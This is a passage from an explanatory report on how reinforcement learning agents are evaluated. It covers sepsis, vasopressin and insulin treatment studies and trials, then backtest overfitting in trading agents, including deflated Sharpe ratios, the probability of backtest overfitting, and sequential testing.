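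Local practice also affects an agent's inputs. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors add vasopressin, a second blood-pressure drug, for patients already on norepinephrine. Typically, doctors in a Pittsburgh hospital group waited until the norepinephrine dose reached 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while those in a Californian group added vasopressin at 0.14. The norepinephrine dose was one of the four most influential inputs to the researchers' agent, but it reflects doctors' habits as well as the patient's condition. The same dose may mean a sicker patient in one hospital than in another.

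The remedy depends on the cause. If the training data include too few patients of one type, developers need to add more, and if records are inconsistent, they need to use common definitions. If practice differs between hospitals, they can retrain the agent on local records, but the new policy then needs its own evaluation.

### The AI Clinician in the emergency department

A model can run into trouble even when it moves between departments of the same hospital. Sepsis treatment often starts in the emergency department, hours before a patient reaches intensive care. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried the AI Clinician on emergency patients and found that the measurements it needs were often missing. They concluded that current models trained on intensive care data face difficulties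 in emergency sepsis care. The researchers included Matthieu Komorowski, who led the original AI Clinician study.

The AI Clinician uses all of its variables to assign a patient to a state, so any missing values have to be filled in. Intensive care studies often carry the last reading forward, but a patient who has just arrived may have no earlier reading. If the software fills in the average level of lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, a patient in shock can be assigned to the same state as a much healthier patient and get the same dose, even if the policy is excellent for that state. Nauka and colleagues' finding concerns whether the agent can identify an emergency patient's state. It does not show how well the agent would treat patients if it could.

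### From one intensive care database to another

In 2021, Roggeveen and colleagues trained a sepsis policy on the Boston database and tested it on one from Amsterdam, where both the patients and the doctors' habits were markedly different. In off-policy evaluation, the policy scored higher than the doctors in both places. Researchers have since used the same design for other treatments. Two of these studies used MIMIC-IV for training and eICU for testing. Desman and colleagues trained an agent called GLUCOSE to choose hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained an agent to choose daily steroid doses for sepsis. The table gives the estimated returns, which are on different scales in the two studies.

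| Study | Agent, Boston | Doctors, Boston | Agent, eICU | Doctors, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin after heart surgery | 0.00 | −1.29 | −0.63 | −1.02 |
| Steroids for sepsis | 1.94 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.71 |

GLUCOSE kept its lead in eICU, but the lead shrank by 70%, from 1.29 to 0.39. Some of that drop would probably have occurred with new patients in Boston too, because the researchers trained 200 models and picked the one with the best cautious estimate on the Boston test patients. Luck in that selection raised the Boston score but not the eICU score.

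Desman and colleagues also compared the agent's doses with those of two senior endocrinologists, who had seen each patient's whole record, including what happened next. The agent's average error was 0.90 units of insulin in Boston, against 1.97 for the treating doctors, and 1.90 units in eICU, against 2.24. The agent's lead was therefore much smaller in the new hospitals. This comparison does not depend on off-policy evaluation, but it covers only 20 patients and measures agreement with experts, not the effect the doses would have had on patients.

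In the steroid study, the agent's lead over the doctors was about the same in both databases, but the estimates cannot be right. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and the researchers also tried adding daily bonuses of at most 0.15 for better organ function and blood sugar. Because 32.3% of the eICU patients died, the doctors' average reward from survival and death alone was about +0.35. Seven days of maximum bonuses would raise it to 1.4. The study estimated 1.71, which is at least 0.3 too high, and that error is larger than the agent's claimed advantage of 0.11.

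A second off-policy estimate is evidence that the policy's advantage did not come purely from chance patterns among the Boston patients, since such an advantage should have disappeared on records the policy had never seen. But a bias present in both sets of records will affect both estimates. In the invented example of 2,000 patients, if doctors at a second hospital also gave the drug mostly to severe cases, its records would lead to almost exactly the same wrong conclusion.

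The second database may also contain less evidence about the policy than the first. On the first day, the steroid agent would have treated 55% of the Boston patients, and doctors treated 63%. In eICU the figures were 22% and 47%, so the agent disagreed with the doctors much more often. The researchers also excluded every patient who never received steroids, although the agent's main advice was to give steroids to fewer patients.

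Favourable estimates are so common that another one adds little evidence. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues reviewed 36 papers on intensive care from before April 2022. Every paper reported that the agent outperformed the clinicians on past data, but none showed that patients did better. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in all of the papers, mainly because of how the policies had been evaluated. *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024) also reported a favourable estimate, with the survival rate rising by up to 10%, but the researchers warned that the results might not apply directly in clinics.

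### The vasopressin study

The vasopressin study, OVISS, is the most thorough of these retrospective tests. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine is not raising blood pressure enough, but no randomised trial has established the best time to start it. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained an agent on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. The agent decided every hour, for up to five days, whether to start vasopressin. They tested the rule it learned on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

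The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the outside patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier and while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. The rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' action matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

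None of this evidence comes from randomised trials, and patients whose doctors happened to follow the rule may have differed from the rest. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that survival depends on how severe the sepsis is when vasopressin starts, not on the exact timing. According to Kalimouttou and colleagues, an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45%, which is not a large increase. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could matter a great deal.

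The researchers ran more checks than most, and several of them weaken the result. Among the 628 Californian patients, the estimated advantage was 15 points with an interval from −48 to 129, so the rule may have been no better than the doctors there. The results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave each part of the reward equal weight. They also made two deliberately meaningless comparisons, such as whether patients died in an odd or even hour, and correctly found no effect.

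The original reward weights were also questionable. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critique for intensive care doctors, points out that the reward gave one point for each hour survived in intensive care and took away 20 for a death. A patient well enough to leave after 24 hours therefore scored the same as one who died after 44. Its author also objects that the training method could choose, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, but still supports testing such an agent on patients, with a doctor checking its decisions.

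Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths, but they did not test this rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule would need randomised trials before bedside use, and no trial of it appears to have followed. The Cleveland Clinic has registered a randomised pilot, listed in Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, that compares earlier with later vasopressin in about 300 patients. A result favouring earlier vasopressin would support the agent's general advice to start sooner, but would not show that its hour-by-hour decisions are better than simply telling clinicians to start sooner.

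### Policies for one patient, a group or everyone

All of these agents apply one policy to every patient, though two people with the same readings can respond differently to the same drug. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured how much this worsens performance. They used records of sepsis patients to build 770 simulators, each fitted to one patient, and grouped the patients into clusters of 11 whose simulators made similar predictions. They kept one patient from each cluster for testing, 70 in all. They then trained policies on a single patient's simulator, on a model of the other ten patients in a cluster, or on a model of a population of 100 patients.

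The table gives the results on the 70 test patients when the policies acted at fixed intervals. A lower organ-failure score is better, and lactate is safe below 4 millimoles per litre.

| Policy trained on | Organ-failure score after 96 hours | Patients who did better than under the population policy | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own simulator | 5.6 | 91% | 97% |
| The patient's cluster | 6.6 | 71% | 91% |
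| The population | 7.3 | – | 89% |

The top row shows an upper limit that no hospital could reach with a new patient. Its policy was trained and tested on the same simulator, which was fitted to data from the patient's whole stay, and a hospital doesn't have those data at admission. The cluster policies are closer to practical use because they were never trained on the test patient. But the researchers chose the cluster using the test patient's own simulator, so a hospital would first have to work out a new patient's cluster from a few early readings.

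The benefit of the cluster policies also varied. When the policies could choose the time of each decision as well as the dose, the cluster policy still gave better organ-failure scores than the population policy, but slightly less time with safe lactate. In a smaller test of offline learning on ten patients, one method gained as much from clusters as from individual data, and a second gained almost nothing until it had individual data. With a third, conservative Q-learning, the cluster policy did worse than the population policy. Training only on similar patients leaves fewer examples of each treatment, which may be why the results varied so much by method.

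### Medical language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models for medicine, but they mostly test them on questions instead of treatment. In 2025, Pan and colleagues trained MedVLM-R1, a small model that reads both images and text, on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans. The training raised its accuracy from 62% to 95% on new questions about MRI scans, from 51% to 70% on CT scans and from 53% to 69% on X-rays. The gains on CT scans and X-rays, which it hadn't been trained on, were about half the gain on MRI scans.

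These questions have known answers, so the researchers could score the model directly, without off-policy evaluation. The model's answer also doesn't affect the next scan. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would manage a patient over several days in an unfamiliar hospital. *MedGym* similarly distinguishes its own treatment simulators from MedAgentGym, an environment for training language model agents in biomedical coding and reasoning.

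### Trials of insulin-dosing agents

Insulin is a good candidate for a first trial, because glucose responds within hours and doctors can measure it cheaply. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called RL-DITR, trained on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One network learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond, and a second learned to choose doses using those predictions. The researchers also trained the second network to imitate doctors, to keep its doses within a reasonable range. Its doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units in the original hospitals and 1.20 in an outside test set, so it matched doctors almost as closely on the outside data.

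The researchers then used the agent to treat 16 patients for five days. Doctors reviewed its recommendations and adopted 90% of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 millimoles per litre in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia. However, the trial had no comparison group, and many of the patients would have improved under any competent doctor, because people admitted to hospital for uncontrolled diabetes get regular meals and close attention.

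Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with a randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals to either an AI dosing system or senior endocrinologists, again for five days. The paper describes the system only as AI-based, but it appears to be RL-DITR or a closely related system, since the two teams share several members and a hospital, and the paper refers to an earlier proof-of-concept trial.

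Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to count the system as no worse than the endocrinologists if the interval stayed above −6, which it did. The trial did not show that the system was better. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The endocrinologists' patients did about as well as the system's, which suggests that much of the improvement among the earlier 16 patients could have come from ordinary hospital care.

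If the system is a reinforcement learning agent, this trial is much stronger evidence than any of the database studies, because the system's doses changed patients' glucose and it then had to respond to the results. The trial was still an easy test. Doctors reviewed each dose before the patient received it, although they accepted 752 of 760. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and it measured glucose over five days, not complications or survival. All three hospitals were in the city where RL-DITR's training data had been collected.

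Other trials of "AI-assisted" insulin systems do not necessarily add to this evidence. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, warns that the label covers many different computational methods. A successful trial is evidence about reinforcement learning only if the system used it.

### Agents that learn during use

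The insulin agent learned from records and simulated patients before anyone used it. An agent that sends text messages can keep learning from the people it serves, because a badly chosen message does little harm. In 2024, Lauffenburger and colleagues reported the REINFORCE trial, in which an agent sent text messages encouraging people with diabetes to take their tablets. Electronic pill bottles recorded whether they did, and the agent used these records to adjust the messages to each person.

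The trial randomised 60 participants. Those who received messages took their medication more reliably than the comparison group, by 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). But the comparison group received no messages, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the agent's learning and how much came from simply being reminded. Separating the two would require a third group whose messages were picked at random.

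An agent that keeps learning during use avoids part of the problem of moving between hospitals, because it collects data on the situations that its own choices bring about. However, the policy changes during a trial and may differ from person to person, so the trial's result applies to the learning procedure rather than to a single policy that another clinic could copy.

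## Trading agents and the limits of backtests

A medical agent needs a clinical trial because hospital records do not show how patients would have fared under a dose that nobody gave. Price records have less of this problem because a small order hardly moves the market. A backtest on past prices can therefore show roughly what an agent would have earned from almost any series of trades. Backtests cost very little and put no money at risk, so developers can run thousands of them, and the best result will usually look good even if none of the strategies works.

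### Training on a replay of past prices

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical set-up, in which an agent trades ten cryptocurrencies every five minutes. The state has 81 numbers: the cash in the account, the price of each coin, the amount of each coin the agent holds, and six indicators per coin, such as trading volume. A fee of 0.3% of each trade is deducted from the reward. The agent starts each episode with only cash and trades through the recorded prices from beginning to end. It goes through the same recording repeatedly, adjusting its policy along the way.

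Every episode replays the same prices, and only the cash and holdings differ, so training on a replay is more like training on one maze than on 1,000. The ten coins almost never have exactly the same prices at two different moments, so a network could plausibly learn to recognise a moment by its prices and remember which coin rose next, much as the maze agents remembered which objects added points.

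Real patterns in prices are also weak. *Plan Before You Trade* (Go, Deb and Banerjee, 2026) notes that forecasts often explain less than 1% of the variation in monthly returns on data not used to build them. Analysts usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from T years of data has a standard error of about 1/√T. If a strategy's true ratio is 0.5, it takes 16 years of data for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero.

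Few market patterns stay the same for 16 years. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that a profitable pattern weakens as other traders exploit it. A new regulation or a change in interest rates can end one.

Developers also have many settings to choose from. Gort and colleagues varied six, including the learning rate and the width of the network, which gave 2,700 combinations. Even a simple rule that compares a short-term average price with a long-term one has at least five adjustable numbers, according to Bailey and colleagues, so there are billions of versions to try across thousands of securities.

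Holding back the last few years of data as a test gives less protection against overfitting than it seems to. Prices are public, and Bailey and colleagues argue that an experienced researcher knows how markets behaved in the test years and may design the strategy accordingly, even without meaning to. If the test period is short, a good strategy can also fail or a bad one pass by chance. Bailey and colleagues cite a recommendation to use this kind of test only with at least 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. Most importantly, the result is not adjusted for the number of strategies the developer tried.

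### How luck produces a winner

Suppose a developer backtests 100 independent strategies, none of which has any skill. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but after one year of data the estimates are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of them will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average. The expected best result is approximately:

expected best Sharpe ratio = σ × [(1 − g) × z(1 − 1/N) + g × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

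N is the number of strategies, and σ is the standard deviation of their estimated Sharpe ratios. z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e and g are constants of about 2.718 and 0.577. For 100 strategies, the two z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the part in square brackets is 2.53. With one year of data, σ is 1 and the formula gives 2.53, while with five years σ falls to 1/√5, or 0.45, and the formula gives 1.13.

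| Strategies tried | One year of data | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

A developer can find a strategy that looks misleadingly good without a huge search. With five years of data, testing the first ten strategies raises the expected best result by 0.70, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only another 0.33.

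*VST* (2026), a paper on agents that exchange trading signals, applies this formula and gives an example from real searches. The top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios had a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71, while the median for all 852 was −0.23. Some of the top 20 may really have been better than the rest, but a reader who saw only the 0.71 could not judge how much of it came from selection.

The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare the winner with the best result expected from luck, instead of with zero. They also adjust for returns that do not follow a normal distribution:

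deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio and SR₀ is the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck, both per period (for example, per day), not per year. The number of returns is n, their skewness is s and their kurtosis is k, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Φ converts the result into a probability. A value near 1 means that luck in the selection is unlikely to explain the winner's record.

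Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns. Against a benchmark of zero, its probabilistic Sharpe ratio is 0.9996, so its performance looks almost certain to be real. Against a benchmark of 1.13, roughly the highest ratio expected by chance from 100 independent strategies with no skill, the result is 0.79, well below the 0.95 that researchers usually require. The strategy would need an annual ratio of about 1.87 to reach 0.95. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, proposed a similar correction, which applies a "haircut" to the reported Sharpe ratio based on the number of tests.

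These corrections depend on a full count of the strategies tried, which Bailey and colleagues say published backtests almost never include. The count is also hard to define for trained agents. Fifty versions of an agent that differ only in learning rate may make nearly the same trades, and so provide fewer than 50 independent chances of a lucky result.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

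Bailey and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate how often picking the best backtest leads to a poor choice. It needs only the daily profits and losses of every version tried. For example, a developer might run four versions of a strategy and divide the results into four equal blocks of time. The profits are in thousands of dollars.

| Version | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
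|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 12 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 10 |
| X | −2 | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Z | −1 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Version W has the highest total, but only because of one block. For each of the six ways to choose two of the four blocks, the developer finds the version with the highest profit in those two blocks and checks how it ranks in the other two.

| Blocks used to choose | Version chosen | Blocks used to test | Profit in the test | Rank in the test |
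|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | W | C and D | −4 | 4th |
| A and C | W | B and D | 1 | 3rd |
| A and D | W | B and C | −1 | 4th |
| B and C | X | A and D | −5 | 4th |
| B and D | Y | A and C | 3 | 2nd |
| C and D | Z | A and B | −3 | 4th |

The chosen version ends up in the bottom half in five of the six splits, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 5/6, or 83%. Picking a version at random would give 50%. The chosen version also loses money in four of the six tests, a share that Bailey and colleagues report separately as the probability of loss.

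Formally, the developer counts the rank from the bottom and divides it by the number of versions plus one to get a relative rank, ω. A version ranked fourth out of four gets 1/5, and one ranked second gets 3/5. The developer then calculates λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the version ranks below the median. Here λ is −1.39 in four splits, −0.41 in one and +0.41 in one. The spread of these values shows how consistent the choice is, and the share below zero is the probability of overfitting.

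Real applications use more blocks and usually rank versions by Sharpe ratio. Sixteen blocks give 12,870 splits. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if the probability of overfitting is above 5%. In one of their examples, the selected versions had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 in the blocks used to choose them, but about 78% of the results in the other blocks were negative, and the probability of overfitting was 74%. For a real investment strategy, it was about 4%.

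A strategy can have a low probability of overfitting and still lose money. If all the versions lose but one consistently loses least, the probability is close to zero. The developer must also include every version tried, even the failures.

Bailey and colleagues define overfitting as a fault in choosing between strategies, not in fitting each one. An agent that trained on all four blocks and memorised them would pass their test, because it would rank highly in every split. The profits used in the test therefore have to come from periods the agent did not train on.

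### Walk-forward testing and cross-validation

In walk-forward testing, the agent trains on one period and trades in the next, then both periods move forward. Go and colleagues trained agents on eight years of prices, chose their settings on the ninth and tested them on the tenth, retraining them for each of the test years 2023, 2024 and 2025. Over the three years, agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, returned an average of 13.4% and 13.8% a year on Dow Jones shares, but only 1.1% and 1.2% on currencies.

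Other researchers have applied the method over longer periods. Belyakov (2026), in *AlphaZeroBeta*, applied it to the years 2014 to 2024 for an agent designed to profit whether the market rises or falls. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, retrained an agent every year on the previous ten years of data and tested it from 2000 to 2020. They report a compound return of 24.6%, which by their formula is the total for all 21 years, or about 1% a year.

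Walk-forward testing resembles real use because the agent never trains on prices from after the test. However, it follows a single path through history. Gort and colleagues object that one validation period covers one kind of market, so an agent may look skilled because that period was a boom. Repeating the test over many years helps, but a developer who runs 50 designs through the same years and reports the best one is still selecting for luck.

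Cross-validation tests the agent in more kinds of market. The developer divides the history into blocks and uses each in turn as the test, training on all the others, so an agent tested on 2008 may have trained on 2009. More seriously, information leaks between neighbouring days. Many agents' states include the average price over the past 120 trading days, so their inputs for the first 119 days after a test block include prices from that block. The Q-values the agent learns for the days just before the block also depend on rewards from inside it.

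The remedy is to exclude a gap of days on each side of the test block from training. With 1,000 trading days split into five blocks, a 120-day gap after a test block removes 15% of the 800 training days. Gaps do not remove slower links between periods, such as interest rates that stay low for years, so cross-validation is better for choosing between designs than for predicting what the chosen one will earn. A walk-forward test on years not used to choose the design is more convincing for that prediction.

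### Using the probability to reject agents

Gort and colleagues used the probability of overfitting to decide which of their cryptocurrency agents to trust. They trained the agents on prices from February to April 2022, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method. They divided this period into five blocks, then trained on three and validated on the other two, in ten splits. They calculated the probability of overfitting by dividing the validation profits into 14 blocks, and rejected any agent with a probability of 10% or above. They then tested all the agents on May and June 2022, when the cryptocurrency market crashed twice.

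They applied this procedure to PPO, SAC and TD3. For comparison, they also tuned PPO agents with a single validation period and with ordinary five-block cross-validation.

| Agent or portfolio | Probability of overfitting | Decision | Investment return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary cross-validation | 7.9% | accept | −55.5% |
| PPO, ten splits | 8.0% | accept | −35.0% |
| TD3, ten splits | 9.6% | accept | −59.1% |
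| PPO, single validation period | 17.5% | reject | −49.4% |
| SAC, ten splits | 21.3% | reject | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten coins | – | – | −47.8% |
| Market index | – | – | −50.8% |

They concluded that less overfitted agents earned more, but this holds only for the PPO agent trained on ten splits. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than one of the rejected agents, and TD3 passed the test but lost nearly as much as SAC. Every agent lost money, and all but one did worse than holding equal amounts of the ten coins. The probability measures whether a choice between versions holds up within the training months, so it could not show that the following two months would be different.

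The agents also sold everything when an index of cryptocurrency volatility rose above about 90. Gort and colleagues set this limit by averaging the index over the two crashes in the test period, so nobody could have known it in April. The rule makes the comparison with the coin portfolio and the market index too favourable to the agents.

The study shows that the calculation is practical for trained agents, but five agents over 58 days of falling prices are weak evidence of whether rejecting agents in this way improves results. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) later applied the probability, using 16 blocks, to trading strategies generated by a language model. The software records every strategy the model tries and includes them all in the calculation, so a developer cannot leave out the failures.

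### A backtest that made 55.5% a year

Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, compared five training algorithms on the shares of 20 large American companies. The paper is dated June 2021 but appeared online in September 2026. The agents trained on prices from 2000 to 2018 and traded in 2019 and 2020. In a second version, Wang and Zhang retrained each agent during those two years on all the data available at the time.

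| Algorithm | Annual return, trained once | Annual return, retrained | Sharpe ratio, trained once | Sharpe ratio, retrained | Beta, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 55.5% | 29.8% | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| TD3 | 42.0% | 41.9% | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| SAC | 39.0% | 40.4% | 1.33 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| PPO | 27.9% | 32.2% | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| A2C | 20.5% | 29.8% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

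The winning agent's 55.5% return is partly a result of taking more risk in a rising market. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, here the S&P 500 index. The agent's portfolio had a beta of 1.24, which means it tends to rise or fall by 12.4% when the index rises or falls by 10%. Wang and Zhang estimate that market movements leave about 22 percentage points of return a year unexplained. At its worst, the portfolio was down 33.5% from its peak.

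Even the 22 points may not reflect the agent's skill. Wang and Zhang picked the 20 largest companies in the index that had complete records since 2000. Companies become that large partly because their shares have risen, and nobody in 2000 could have known which ones would. They acknowledge this survivorship bias, but they compared the agents only with the whole index and a strategy based on price forecasts. A simple check would have been to compare the agents with a portfolio holding equal amounts of the same 20 shares. The reward formula also leaves out trading costs.

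The ranking of the algorithms is weak evidence too. Over two years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.7, so the difference between 1.38 and 1.33 is too small to rank them. The winner's return fell by almost half when it was retrained on more recent data, which should have helped if it had learned a lasting pattern. Wang and Zhang suggest that DDPG was hard to tune for every retraining period and that the version trained once had been tuned individually. They describe only a training period and a test period for the agents, so it is unclear which data guided that tuning. They also do not report how much results varied between training runs.

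Oddly, the retrained DDPG and A2C agents have annual returns of 29.82% and 29.83% and the same largest loss, but different Sharpe ratios and betas. The paper does not explain this. The results are consistent with the simpler explanation that any agent that stayed invested in these 20 shares would have done well in 2019 and 2020.

### Language models that have read about the test period

Some newer trading agents are language models that use news and prices to decide what to buy. A model trained on text up to 2025 may have seen which companies soared in 2023 and why. If a developer tests it as though it were January 2023, it can do well by recalling what happened next, even if the backtest supplies no later information. Removing dates and company names from the prompt helps only partly, because the rest of the news may still identify the event.

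The Qwen models that completed benchmark problems from memory had the same advantage, but a mathematics problem is easier to replace than a year of market history. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, FinForesight, that compared models' forecasts for periods covered by their training text with their forecasts for later periods and in real time. Scores were generally too high for the periods the text covered.

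The statistics for selection bias do not detect this problem. A model that has memorised the whole test period will do well in every block, so its estimated probability of overfitting will be close to zero, and a high enough Sharpe ratio will remain significant after deflation. The clean test uses data from after the model's training text ends.

Testing on later data does not solve the selection problem, however. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtests of language-model agents, treats choosing prompts, memory settings and models as a form of search. It gives the example of FinMem, an agent whose developers chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test. They repeated the trial five times and applied a statistical test, but neither step corrects for choosing the setting on the test data.

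### Four models searching for strategies

*Report2Alpha-Bench*, published in November 2026, tests language models on data from after the period they were given. Zhang, Yang and Meng gave four models research reports by Chinese brokers and market data for 2022 and 2023. Over seven rounds, each model wrote factors, which are formulas that score every share each day to predict which will do best, and could then improve them using backtests on those two years. The researchers used a fixed rule to select a set of good factors that were not too similar, based only on the 2022–2023 results. They then scored that set on data from 2024 and 2025, after removing the part of the returns that came from common styles such as favouring small companies.

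The table gives average annual Sharpe ratios. The figures for the selected sets exclude three runs where the set was empty, one for each model except gpt-6.1-sol. The last two columns cover the 20 factors in each run that did best in 2022–2023, each scored on its own.

| Model | Selected set, 2022–2023 | Selected set, 2024–2025 | Top 20 factors, 2022–2023 | Top 20 factors, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
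| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.86 | 4.48 | 3.93 | 3.24 |
| gpt-6.1-terra | 3.74 | 4.28 | 3.83 | 2.78 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 3.86 | 2.87 | 3.73 | 2.29 |
| muse-spark-1.3 | 3.68 | 2.30 | 3.67 | 2.03 |

All four models produced overfitted factors. When the researchers scored the factors one at a time, every model did worse on the 2024–2025 data than on the 2022–2023 data, with Sharpe ratios falling by between 0.69 for gpt-6.1-sol and 1.64 for muse-spark-1.3. The scores for whole sets of factors don't show this for the two GPT models. The sets looked almost equally good on the earlier data, and on the later data the GPT sets held up while the DeepSeek and Muse sets fell by 0.99 and 1.38. But the earlier score is the average of a set's separate factors, whereas the later one is for all of them combined, and combining factors that differ from one another raises the Sharpe ratio.

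The models that kept performing well on new data had generated more varied factors. The average correlation between factors from the same round was 0.31 and 0.37 for the GPT models, compared with 0.62 for DeepSeek and 0.54 for Muse. In later rounds, DeepSeek and Muse mostly made small changes to factors that already did well, which improved results on the 2022–2023 data more easily than on new data. Across the 28 runs, more variety was associated with higher scores, but this does not prove that variety was the cause.

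Each model processed each report only once, and the scores ignore trading costs. Zhang, Yang and Meng also warn that the models' training data may include information about 2024 and 2025, so the test may be partly contaminated even for the models whose performance held up.

These agents searched for strategies by writing formulas, which a separate program turned into trades. No model learned from trading rewards, so the results show how well strategies found by a broad search hold up on later data, but do not measure how well a policy trained by reinforcement learning would do.

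### Tests that stay valid under repeated looks

An agent that searches for trading strategies can run indefinitely, checking a strategy every day, dropping it if it does badly and reporting success as soon as the result looks significant. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the researcher checks the result once, at a time fixed in advance. Each further check raises that chance.

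Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, propose a procedure called PROMOTE that allows unlimited looks. Before testing begins, the researcher registers the exact code of the strategy, its costs and its settings. The strategy then starts with one unit of imaginary wealth, which changes after each trading day:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × score)

The score is the day's return after costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the stake is a fraction of the wealth, fixed in advance. With a stake of 0.1, a score of +0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a score of −0.5 multiplies it by 0.95. If the strategy has no edge, the wealth does not grow on average. Jean Ville proved that the chance of it ever reaching 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs and however often anyone looks. PROMOTE averages the results of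 five stakes, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the best one.

When there are several strategies, they share the 5% risk of a false alarm. With 24 strategies and equal shares, each must reach 24 × 20 = 480. A strategy registered later gets part of whatever risk is left, and dropping a strategy does not free its share. A small change to an old strategy counts as registering a new one.

Benhamou and colleagues simulated research programmes in which no strategy had an edge. The table gives the percentage that still approved at least one.

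| Procedure | 24 strategies fixed in advance | Strategies that an agent chose along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test, repeated | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Threshold of 20 for every strategy | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| PROMOTE | 0.0% | 1.8% |

This protection makes detection slow. When the researchers added a real edge worth 14.4% a year before costs to one strategy, PROMOTE detected it in 70% of simulations, typically after 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. It detected an edge of 9.6% a year in only 8% of simulations and never detected one of 4.8%. An edge of 28.8% a year typically took about four years to detect.

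They also ran 24 calendar rules, such as holding shares only at the turn of the month, on real prices from 2015 to May 2026. PROMOTE approved none of them, and the highest wealth any rule reached was 1.93. In early 2016, repeated ordinary tests approved a rule based on January returns, but that rule lost 0.9% a year over the whole period. These were fixed rules, so PROMOTE has not yet been shown to work on a trading agent trained by reinforcement learning.

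Approval means that a strategy probably had an edge at some point after its registration, not that it still has one. Benhamou and colleagues recommend that approvals expire and that renewal require fresh evidence. They also warn that a language model's knowledge of the test years can undermine the guarantee. Registering strategies today and testing them only on future returns avoids that problem, but it requires waiting for those returns, regardless of computing power.

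## Agents trained in simulated markets

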